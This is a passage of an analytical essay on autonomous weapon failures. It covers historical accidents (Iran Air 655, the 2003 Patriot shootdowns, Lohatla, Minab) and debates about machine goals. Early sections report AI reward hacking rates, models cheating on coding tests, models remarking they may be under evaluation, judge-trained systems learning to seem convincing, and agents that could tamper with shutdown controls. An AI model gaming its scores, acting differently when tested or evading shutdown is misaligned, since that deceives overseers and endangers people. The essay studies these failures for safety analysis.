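The models didn't all work under the same conditions, so the figures are a rough guide. Fable 5.1 also passed fewer tasks, but Fable 5's rate was still 67 per cent on the tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Other tests give much lower rates. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rates range from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining results from different tests, because they offer different opportunities to cheat. The results therefore don't show that AI in general cheats 73 per cent of the time, or that the problem is over because one model scored zero.

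People also disagree about what the cheating shows about the models. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every coding model tested tried to find the answer instead of deriving it, and considers this a learned shortcut, "not a sign of intelligence". A sceptic about machine creativity can accept that explanation and still worry about weapons, because a learned shortcut can kill someone as easily as a clever idea.

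### Attacking head on

AlphaDogfight, a contest of simulated air battles that DARPA held in August 2020, is an example closer to combat. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020), a program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat an elite Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0. A DARPA commentator praised the program's "superhuman aiming ability" but stressed that it had worked in one specific scenario.

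The Center for Public Integrity reports that the program turned straight towards its opponent, fired head on and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, American pilots normally may not face off directly or come within 500 feet of one another. The rule prevents accidents and also reflects a danger in real combat, where a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage.

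The scoring probably explains the tactic. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and the team's own program, which came second. An aircraft did damage while its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and almost straight ahead. The damage per second at a distance of *d* feet was (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500, so shooting from 1,000 feet did four times as much damage as shooting from 2,500. The score did not reward flying safely.

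Pope and colleagues trained several sub-programs, each with its own scoring rule. One earned extra points for getting behind its opponent and learned to seek that position. Two others had no such bonus and learned to attack from every side, including head on. These results show how removing one term from a score can change a pilot's tactics, though the programs were not Heron's.

Whether this was a specification failure depends on what the Air Force wanted. An aircraft without a crew could reasonably take risks that would kill a pilot, but wreckage from its target could still destroy it. Heron's program shot down other programs 213 times and lost 16 times. If wreckage had destroyed its aircraft after one kill in ten, its losses would have risen from 16 to about 37.

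The program also shows that a capable system doesn't automatically protect itself. Each fight ended with the kill, so surviving for another minute was worth nothing. This is consistent with Omohundro's argument.

### What each remedy can fix

Narrow missions help prevent every kind of failure. A more distinctive target reduces false identifications, a smaller range of conditions leaves less room for surprises, and a system with fewer options has fewer ways to score well without doing what was intended. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of the last point. Under certain assumptions, an imperfect objective can remain useful if the system's abilities are limited enough, but a sufficiently capable system pursuing the same objective would cause a catastrophe. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official says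 that people who use AI for a narrow job can still judge whether its answers look right.

Limiting a weapon to a narrow mission does not help if its instruction is wrong, as when the Harpy, which is built to attack radars, finds one on a school roof. The limit also rules out some weapons that armies may want, such as the swarms Marks discusses.

Testing is best at finding frequent errors in conditions that testers can reproduce. It is less useful when the battlefield differs from the test. Pope and colleagues found that the same program, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on a different type of graphics processor. The program made 50 decisions a second, so the differences accumulated and occasionally turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the later decimal places. The simulator had also given every program perfect information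 about its opponent's position, which no real aircraft has.

A system may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Some diesel cars did this during emissions checks because their makers had programmed them to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found very rare cases in which models wrote that they might be in an evaluation. A general-purpose model controlling a drone might learn to behave differently in tests, though a missile that follows fixed rules won't.

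Testers who find an exploit can block it, but Luo and colleagues found that blocking one route to the answers could leave another open. They therefore repaired the test and had models attempt it again. After the final repairs, no attempt reached the protected answers. Software developers can easily repeat this cycle, but in peacetime an army has no real enemy to test against.

Human approval works best against misidentification. In the town with 68 flagged people, a reviewer who rejected 90 per cent of the mistaken flags would leave about 5 civilians in danger, while one who rejected 20 per cent would leave 39. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that supervision in combat tends towards the second result, for much the same reasons as Cummings. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days.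 That averages about one every four minutes, day and night, although many people share the work and some targets take days of preparation.

Subtle mistakes are even harder to catch. Breaking Defense (2025) describes an experiment in which AI drafted military plans, some of which left out the right kind of sensor for the weather. A reviewer would have to know about sensors to notice. Approval can also become another imperfect score if a system is trained to earn it. METR warns that a system trained to satisfy a judge may learn to be convincing instead of doing what people want. A targeting system that earned points for approved strikes could learn which descriptions get approved.

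Better objectives can work, as the last column of the drone table shows, but only for harms that the designers have thought of and can measure. Instructions have the same weakness. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use a particular trick, invalid sales almost disappeared, but the effect on programming exploits was smaller. The researchers also knew which trick to forbid, which a weapon's designers often would not. Letting models skip an impossible task reduced cheating by some models but not by others. Designers could similarly let a weapon return without attacking and not deduct points for it.

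Another approach is to take the decision to stop away from the learning system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends shutdown controls that operate outside an AI agent's reasoning, where the agent cannot tamper with them. In a drone, this could be a separate circuit that arms the warhead only after receiving a coded signal from the operator. The drone could not then fire early, and destroying the tower would only prevent it from getting permission.

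If drones need a signal to attack, an enemy could disable them all by jamming it. If armies instead let drones attack whenever they lose contact, a drone that earns points for hits could score more by losing contact.

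## What weapons in service have done

Most of the failures described so far happened in tests, simulations or thought experiments. Weapons in service have also killed people their users wanted to spare, and official investigators have explained several of these deaths in detail. None of the cases is a clean test of an autonomous weapon, because people nearly always had some part in the decision to fire. Their involvement also makes the cases useful, since armies usually promise that a person will supervise autonomous weapons.

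### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner. All 290 people on board died, an American diplomat recalls in an oral history from ADST, a diplomatic history association.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, the combat system that Marks cites as an example. Aegis was designed to track everything nearby and show it to the crew. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Aegis worked as designed and its data were accurate. It could not identify types of aircraft and had never been advertised as able to do so.

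The crew believed that an F-14 fighter was diving towards them. Part of their evidence came from identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radar station sends a signal and a device on the aircraft replies with a code. The Airbus sent a code of the kind airliners use, but a sailor also saw, at least once, a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. He had set the equipment to the distance of the airport, and it did not follow the airliner automatically, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Iran's air force shared that airport, the Airbus was flying towards the ship, and its pilots did not answer the ship's warnings.

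Another sailor then began reporting that the aircraft was losing height. It was climbing, as the display in front of him would have shown, and it was above 13,000 feet when the captain decided to fire. Three others on watch agreed with him, though perhaps only because they had heard him. The officer who advised the captain on air attacks passed on the report without checking the altitude on his own console. The captain was also directing the gun battle and had less than a minute to decide. Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor's mistake was a case of "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack reject information that doesn't fit.

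The displays may have made this easier, because the large screens the senior officers watched could not show altitude as it changed. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended adding a way to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He doubted that the false altitude report had settled the captain's decision, while General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal.

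Crowe also held Iran mainly responsible. The armed forces that fired the missiles aren't the best judges of blame, but their investigators did publish data that contradicted both the crew and Crowe's first public statement. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* points out that he had said the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor.

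People misidentified Flight 655 even though a screen in front of them correctly showed it climbing. Anyone who relies on human supervision has to account for that. It doesn't follow that a computer should have decided instead, because Aegis couldn't tell an airliner from a fighter and would have needed some rule for guessing. A rule to fire only at descending aircraft would have spared Flight 655, but it wouldn't have protected a British pilot who was killed fifteen years later partly because he was descending towards his own base.

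### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can fire at aircraft and ballistic missiles. A person has to authorize each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it.

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings. The Patriot's computer recognized anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, partly by their flight path. Its criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them when it began its descent. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them, got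 no answer from the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, and fired in self-defence.

Other safeguards had already failed. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without a warning in the cockpit. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked one set of IFF codes. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system.

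The computer misidentified the Tornado as a missile. This was also a specification failure, because the aircraft met every criterion that people had written for a missile. The British investigators thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. A better radar would not have helped, since nothing suggests that this one measured the Tornado's path wrongly.

After the accident, commanders kept the launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. On 2 April a Patriot unit reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker near where the target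 should have been and found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot died. Scharre (2016) is less sure why the missile hit that aircraft, writing in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that Army investigators still did not know.

The precaution commanders took after the first accident helped cause the second, because it meant that an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire. The false track was a case of brittleness. The radars may have been arranged in a way their designers had not planned for, and the software could not detect that the missile it was tracking did not exist.

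The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, still judged the Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of the nine did any damage. The Board blamed the shootdowns on poor identification of friend or foe (IFF), weak links between air defence units, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. Training exercises had already exposed the IFF problem, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

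Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down about one friendly flight in 20,000. The first rate is much higher because Iraq fired few missiles, so two mistakes made up a large share of the engagements. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles and the Patriots had made the same two mistakes, that share would have been about 1 per cent. For the same reason, a fairly accurate recogniser flags mostly civilians in a town with few combatants.

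### Why the crews trusted the Patriot

The shootdowns did not surprise John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working with the Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers had told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant for the first minutes of a nuclear war, at the edge of space, where almost any risk of error seemed worth taking. The Patriot operates in lower and much more crowded airspace. Early studies found its automatic mode too brittle for use against aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use it.

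In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step. There were reports of close calls with friendly aircraft but no accident, and the Army was very pleased with the results. It then reduced its crews' training and experience. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about automation in air defence. About twelve years later, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened" to the Patriot in Iraq.

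Hawley himself reported both his prediction and the compliment, so hindsight may have influenced his account. But the British investigators and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, Michael Vane, then the general in charge of air defence artillery, worried about "unwarranted trust in automation".

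Vane asked how a crew could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answers that people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and that while they watch, they lose the skills they would need to take over. Automation therefore often requires more training, although armies tend to expect it to need less. He thinks an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. In his experience, officials consider a weapon to be under human control as long as "a warm body" is at the controls.

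As a rough illustration, suppose the software, the IFF check and the crew each fail to recognize a friendly aircraft once in 100 times. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times. If the crew always agrees with the software, there are only two independent checks, and both fail together once in 10,000 times. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war. With that many observations, three independent checks would still allow an occasional accident, but two would allow a hundred times as many.

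The Army has since taught crews to question the system and added more oversight of decisions to fire. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla. The next day, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) described a "computerised" gun that swung wildly and sprayed hundreds of shells.

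The defence minister gave a quite different account. Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, told parliament that eight guns were in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets. The crews had set the guns to manual, a mode in which the crew aims the barrel and then clamps it in place. The gun at the right-hand end jammed. Technicians repaired it, and when the crew resumed firing, the gun swung left and fired 15 to 20 shots along the row in under a second.

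A board of inquiry later blamed a mechanical failure, a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun, according to *Lekota* (Semono, 2008). Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a similar failure in another country. The board and the police ruled out software and negligence as causes, *Software acquitted* reports (Engelbrecht, 2008). Richard Young, a defence technology expert quoted in the article, was sure that someone had been negligent. He said end-stops would have prevented the gun from turning so far, and that they seemed to have been missing.

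Young and the board could both be right about the mechanics, because a broken connection would explain why the gun turned and missing end-stops would explain why it kept turning. The public has had little chance to check these explanations. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* records an opposition party's demand that a later minister publish the completed findings.

If the official account is correct, nobody had set a computer to choose a target or aim the gun. In that case, the accident provides a lot of evidence about maintenance and almost none about autonomous weapons, contrary to what early headlines suggested.

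### Drones in Libya and Ukraine

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors and an explosive charge. The Signal's *Terminators* describes its use in Tripoli in March 2020 as the first known case of killer robots hunting people.

A UN panel of experts did not identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 drone had killed after choosing its own target. The panel reported that the drones had been "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, but an operator could still have steered every attack. Proving that a drone chose its own target would probably require its internal records, because the wreckage looks much the same either way. Without a confirmed victim or a record of what the drones hit, it is also unknown whether they misidentified anyone.

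In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot just before impact. Some drones therefore carry software that follows a target the pilot has marked on a screen. If the link fails, the drone finishes the attack alone. Under the Pentagon's directive, such a drone would count as semi-autonomous because a person picked the particular target.

There is little public evidence on how well these drones perform, and a manufacturer's hit rate would not show what matters most to civilians, which is how often the drones hit something other than the target. Suppose jamming cuts the link in 60 of 100 attacks. Without the software, those 60 drones miss. With it, 45 of them hit the marked vehicle, 10 miss, and 5 lock onto something else and hit that. The army's hits rise from 40 to 85, but the software also causes 5 wrong hits, which the hit rate would not distinguish from ordinary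 misses.

Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that a Ukrainian drone developer believes an American strike in Iran exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. In that strike, though, the software helped people choose targets rather than guiding the weapon.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. These figures appear in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation.

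Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that they blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Russian-language report on the same investigation, names the AI system as Maven. Maven is a decision-support system, so people formally chose the target. Erfan's headline overstates the case, because AI was only one of several causes and the Pentagon had not published the review.

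Palantir, the company behind Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Palantir and the officials could both be right, because software that accurately passes on an old record hasn't malfunctioned, even if people rely on it too much by not checking the record's age.

The misidentification of the school as a military target seems to have started with out-of-date information. A human analyst with the same file and pictures might have made the same mistake. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because, by the American account, planners had the wrong location for their target, an error that can't be blamed on AI.

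AI may have changed the pace of the strikes in Iran. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. To judge how much this mattered, outsiders would need to know whether anyone had newer images of the school and how long people spent checking that target. An extra hour of checking might have saved the children if another office had newer images, but it would have done little good if none existed.

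The Pentagon has not answered these questions in public. Members of Congress demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed a review of the intelligence. Newsweek found that the Pentagon had still released nothing by 26 November.

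### Whether any weapon had a goal of its own

The cases went wrong in quite different ways.

| Case | Who or what chose the target | Deaths | Route to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The crew | 290 | People misread accurate data, perhaps helped by poor displays |
| Tornado, 2003 | Software classified it and the crew fired | 2 | Misidentification caused by a specification that was too broad |
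| F/A-18, 2003 | Software, after an officer's mistaken order | 1 | Brittleness, and a control that did more than the officer intended |
| Lohatla, 2007 | Nobody | 9 | Mechanical breakdown, on the official account |
| Kargu-2, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | No failure established |
| Drones in Ukraine | The pilot | Unknown | Too little evidence, though misidentification after losing the link is possible |
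| Minab, 2026 | People using decision-support software | More than 150 | Misidentification from old information, with the software's share unsettled |

None of these cases shows an emergent goal. Known faults, or at least ordinary ones, are enough to explain every accident in the table.

Secrecy weakens this finding more in some cases than in others. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, but a Patriot compares radar tracks with stored criteria and doesn't make plans, so it is hard to see how it could have a hidden goal. The Minab strike is less clear, because Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model that can plan. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei did not know what part, if any, the model had played in the strike. Nothing public suggests that Claude pursued an aim of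 its own, and outdated intelligence is enough to explain the strike.

A bigger limitation of this record is that most of these weapons are narrow in design. Omohundro's argument gives no reason to expect an emergent goal in a Patriot battery or a clamped gun, because neither compares plans. Someone who thinks machines can never have goals wouldn't expect one either. The record fits both views equally well, so it is weak evidence for either. It would be stronger evidence if armies had used general-purpose agents to run weapons for years and published the results.

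### Scharre's argument about normal accidents

Paul Scharre's 2016 argument applies even if machines have no goals. He assumed that autonomous weapons would follow the law under most conditions, and asked how bad the results could be when they failed.

He borrowed the idea of a "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways nobody has foreseen. If the system is also tightly coupled, a failure spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow thought that systems with both features would have serious accidents sooner or later, however careful the operators.

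Scharre illustrates this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have revealed it. The reactor overheated, and a second valve opened to release pressure and then stuck. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

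A weapon's danger also depends on how much harm it can do before somebody corrects it. Scharre compares the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely radar. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, while the Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. If both had a fault that made them attack civilian transmitters, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find one. But a Harpy can hit only one target, while a drone with four missiles could hit four. A hundred identical drones could hit 400, because they would all have the same fault. If people had to approve each shot, they would have a chance to stop after the first few.

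Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. But he notes that soldiers rarely all make the same mistake at once, and he worries that a rare failure in an autonomous weapon could spread across a whole fleet and kill large numbers of civilians or friendly troops.

No case in the table is a fleet-wide software failure. The closest thing to a shared fault is the sheared pins in ten South African guns, only one of which killed anyone. The Patriots shared their software and broad criteria, yet about 60 batteries made only two fatal mistakes in a month. One reason may be that people intervened. Commanders put the launchers on standby after the first shootdown, and the Air Force took away the crews' authority to fire on their own after the second. The first change backfired, but people had 11 days to think between the accidents. A swarm of drones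 in battle would leave them far less time, possibly only seconds, so the Patriot record is only slightly reassuring.

The Vincennes incident is some evidence against Scharre's contrast between people and machines. Four people on watch made or supported the same false report that the aircraft was descending, and the captain's adviser accepted it. Human errors can spread too, especially when frightened people listen to one another. That error stayed on one ship, but a software error could be on every ship of the same class.

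### Safe service and human error

Anything with even a tiny chance of going wrong will do so over a long enough period, so calling accidents inevitable tells us little. If a battery has a one in 1,000 chance of an accident each year, it has about a 3 per cent chance of having one over 30 years. Among 60 such batteries, the chance of at least one accident in that time is about 83 per cent. A government might accept that risk for a weapon that kills one pilot when it fails, but not for one that could start a war. Perrow's theory doesn't supply the accident rate, and Scharre himself warns that hidden faults make it hard to estimate.

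Some organizations do much better than the theory suggests. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on how software development contributes to military accidents, notes that the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers and submarines have excellent safety records despite their complicated technology. Scholars call these high-reliability organizations and have proposed them as a model for managing autonomous weapons. Their members look for small problems, learn from failures and defer to whoever knows the most about an issue.

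Hawley admires these organizations too, but he wrote that the Army's Patriot units did not qualify as one in 2003 and still didn't in 2017. The model also depends on people noticing trouble while there is time to act. A sailor on a carrier's deck can stop a launch, but nobody can intervene once a drone has lost its radio link. The same habits can then help only through what people did before take-off, when they tested the drone and decided where to send it, though that could still prevent many accidents.

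A long record without accidents can be weak evidence that a weapon is safe. The Army fielded the Patriot in January 1984, and the system went 19 years, including one war, without shooting down a friendly aircraft. But it had nothing to shoot at for most of that time, and in its next war it killed three friendly airmen in two weeks. The strength of a safety record depends more on how often the weapon has had to tell friends from enemies under wartime conditions than on its years in service.

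The argument from human error is stronger. During the same invasion, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they mistook for an enemy missile site. The Vincennes crew killed about a hundred times as many people as the two Patriot accidents combined, because they misread correct information from their computer. A fair comparison would also need the number of decisions. The Defense Science Board's public summary gives a rough number for Patriots but none for pilots.

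After three decades of watching the Patriot fail, Hawley still doesn't want to abolish its automatic mode, because he thinks crews would need it against a mass missile attack. But in Iraq, crews faced nine missiles in 30 days, while friendly aircraft made 41,000 flights.

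## Whether doubt about machine ability leads writers to underrate failure

People who doubt that machines can create, understand or act might underrate the risk of weapon failures. Once they are convinced that a robot will never turn on its makers, they may not look closely at the other ways it could kill the wrong people. Samuel and Marks seem to be examples. Sharkey shares much of their doubt but seems to be a counterexample.

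### What would count as underrating

A writer can underrate a failure by not noticing it, or by thinking it rarer or easier to repair than it is.

Readers can easily check whether a writer has noticed a failure when the writer's book is about weapons, but not when an essay is about something else. Searle's essay on whether computers have motives, for example, has no reason to discuss radar errors, so leaving them out would not show that he had overlooked them.

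Checking a belief about how rare failures are requires knowing the true failure rate, which depends on what the failures are measured against. Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, a rate that looks high per engagement but low per friendly flight.

A writer who knows a weapon's failure rate will still underrate the problem if he assumes that one fault causes the failures when many rare faults do, because those take longer to find and remove. Suppose a weapon fails on 1 per cent of its missions, and engineers remove each fault the first time it appears. If a single fault causes all the failures, there is a 63 per cent chance that they will find it within 100 missions, and removing it will end the problem. But if 100 different faults each occur once in 10,000 missions, the first 100 missions will expose only about one of them, and the failure rate will drop from 1 per cent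 to 0.99 per cent. Removing 63 of the faults would take about 10,000 missions.

A writer may also accept a failure for the sake of some other benefit without underrating it. Marks puts the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki at about 226,000, but quotes a historian's estimate that invading Japan would have led to about ten million. A weapon that prevented a war on that scale could kill thousands of people by mistake and still save lives overall. Critics who doubt that lethal AI will prevent any such war disagree with Marks about deterrence, not about how often machines fail.

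### Ten writers compared

The ratings in this table are editorial judgements, not the writers' own words, and the third column gives the claim each rating is based on. "Central" means the failure is a main reason for the writer's recommendation. "Manageable" means the writer expects design, testing or supervision to keep the failure tolerable. "Set aside" means the writer mentions the failure but draws no warning from it.

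| Writer | Belief about machines | Failure named, and the claim behind the rating | Rating | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel | They have no will | Malfunctions, which he thought infrequent | Set aside | None on weapons |
| Ganascia and colleagues | They cannot yet recognize what the law protects | Misidentification, which might delay the weapons indefinitely | Set aside | Ask which functions the computer performs |
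| Callender | They are tools | Misuse, for which he blamed the users; he trusted rules on design, testing and use | Manageable | No ban |
| Marks | They cannot create or understand | Brittleness, and code that does what people said and not what they meant; programmers should "minimize" the results | Manageable | Build the weapons, with supervision where possible |
| Parnas | Nobody can have good reason to trust missile-defence software | Conditions that nobody could test or repair in time | Central | Do not rely on a missile shield |
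| Smith | Programs depend on partial models, as people do | The moon taken for missiles, which no proof would have prevented | Central | Slow weapons down |
| Sharkey | They lack the senses and common sense to recognize civilians | Misidentification; nobody could rely on progress with lives at stake | Central | Ban |
| Cummings | They reason badly under uncertainty | Hallucinations, which supervisors will not catch in time | Central | Keep generative AI out of weapon control |
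| Omohundro | They will tend to protect themselves | Instrumental sub-goals, which appear unless designers counteract them | Central | Special precautions in design |
| Russell | They may resist being switched off | Mass killing, because one person could launch thousands of drones | Central | Ban |

Of the eight writers who stress what machines or their software cannot do, four make failure central, so doubt in general doesn't lead to complacency. Which ability they doubt seems to matter more. Samuel and Callender deny that machines have a will or agency, which is a reason not to fear a revolt, while Sharkey and Cummings deny that machines can cope with a confusing situation, which is a reason to expect mistakes. Marks denies both, and his position falls between theirs.

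The eight also differ in what they were replying to. Samuel was answering Wiener's warning, Callender a frightening film, and Ganascia's group an open letter. Marks opens his book with newspaper headlines, including one warning that killer robots will start slaughtering people unless somebody bans them soon. The other four examined something people proposed to rely on: a missile shield, a proof of correctness, an ethical robot soldier or a chatbot. Someone who sets out to calm people will naturally spend less time on what could go wrong.

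If the four "central" ratings were assigned at random among the eight writers, they would match this division about once in 70 tries. That figure makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because eight people can be divided in many ways and this division became visible only after the ratings were done. The writers also aren't a random sample, since they were chosen for arguing clearly about machines.

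Marks's emphasis can change with the occasion, as two interviews show. In the first, which Mind Matters published (2020), the interviewer said that opponents think the weapons can't be trusted, will turn into the Terminator and will kill innocent people. Marks began by separating science fiction from science fact, and said that AI would never be sentient or creative. That answers the fear of a Terminator, but a weapon can be untrustworthy without resembling one. Four years later, a radio host raised the subject of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. According to Mind Matters' *Computer Prof* (2024), Marks blamed HAL's behaviour on faulty programming, not on a decision to take over. He moved from that denial to a warning about failure, saying it would be stupid to hand risky operations to AI.

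Marks does recognize the risk of failure. He warns that AI in a situation nobody planned for can have "catastrophic consequences". One of his examples is a self-driving car that mistakes a windblown plastic bag for a deer. In a footnote to a later essay on the limits of AI, he mentions co-writing a paper on reducing unintended consequences in neural networks.

People who hold the tool view could still undercount failures. Marks remarks that people attribute the past mistakes of the Harpoon, an American anti-ship missile that finds its own way to the target, to human error. If a machine can never be at fault, every accident is treated as a person's mistake and left out of the weapon's failure record. People could classify the Tornado shootdown the same way, because humans wrote the Patriot's overly broad criteria and pressed the button. That may be the right way to assign blame, but a buyer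 who wants to know how often Patriots hit friendly aircraft still needs to count the Tornado.

Ganascia's group made a different mistake. Their doubt about machines led them to underestimate how soon people would use the weapons, because armies may not wait until they work properly. The group did not underestimate how bad the weapons would be.

### Writers who expect machines to have goals

Conversely, someone who worries about machines with goals of their own might overlook the risk of a radar operator misreading a screen.

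Omohundro's argument is about a chess-playing robot, so it understandably doesn't discuss radar. That omission matters if people use the argument to decide which weapons to fear. As far as the public record shows, completely solving the problem of unwanted goals would not have prevented any of the accidents with weapons in service. But OpenAI's agents would still have broken into Hugging Face even if all misidentification had been prevented.

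Russell's case for a ban is mainly about deliberate mass killing and hardly depends on misidentification. It is less useful to a naval officer deciding whether to switch a ship's gun to automatic.

Russell's work on the off switch does include human error, but the bad owner in the earlier example decides at random. The Vincennes crew's mistakes were more dangerous because they all favored firing, whereas a supervisor who flipped a coin would have had an even chance of sparing the airliner.

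Tegmark, Yudkowsky and Soares treat weapons as a small part of the danger from a superintelligence, so they have little reason to study how a Patriot battery fails. Their readers may get the impression that such failures are minor. But people who expect powerful machines can still take ordinary mistakes seriously. Wiener worried about learning machines and also about operators too slow to stop them. Amodei, whose company expects AI to become extremely powerful, refused the Pentagon's terms because current models make too many errors.

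### What surveys have measured

The closest thing to a direct test is a survey of AI experts reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. The answers formed two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals tended to think that anyone could turn off a misbehaving AI and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

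Field also asked how well people knew some terms from AI safety research. Only 21 per cent had a fair or good knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the tendency Omohundro described. Of these, 29 per cent expected AIs to remain tools, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But the first group was only about 23 of the 111 respondents, so a 12-point gap could easily be chance. The gap was wider for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew the term, 15 per cent thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

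Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but worrying about AI could also lead people to read more about it. Most of the safety researchers in the survey had taken part in the fellowship that funded it. Reading a short article, in most cases a warning about technology, barely changed respondents' answers. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so each group seems to know its own terms best.

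A bigger problem is that Field asked about AI that does science better than the best human scientists, not about weapons. A person can consider a machine takeover far-fetched and still worry about a missile that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. One respondent's view was much closer to Sharkey's than to Samuel's. The respondent doubted that neural networks would ever produce AI that capable, but warned that people could "deploy AI tools in situations where they are inappropriate", for example by letting a neural network control a vehicle directly.

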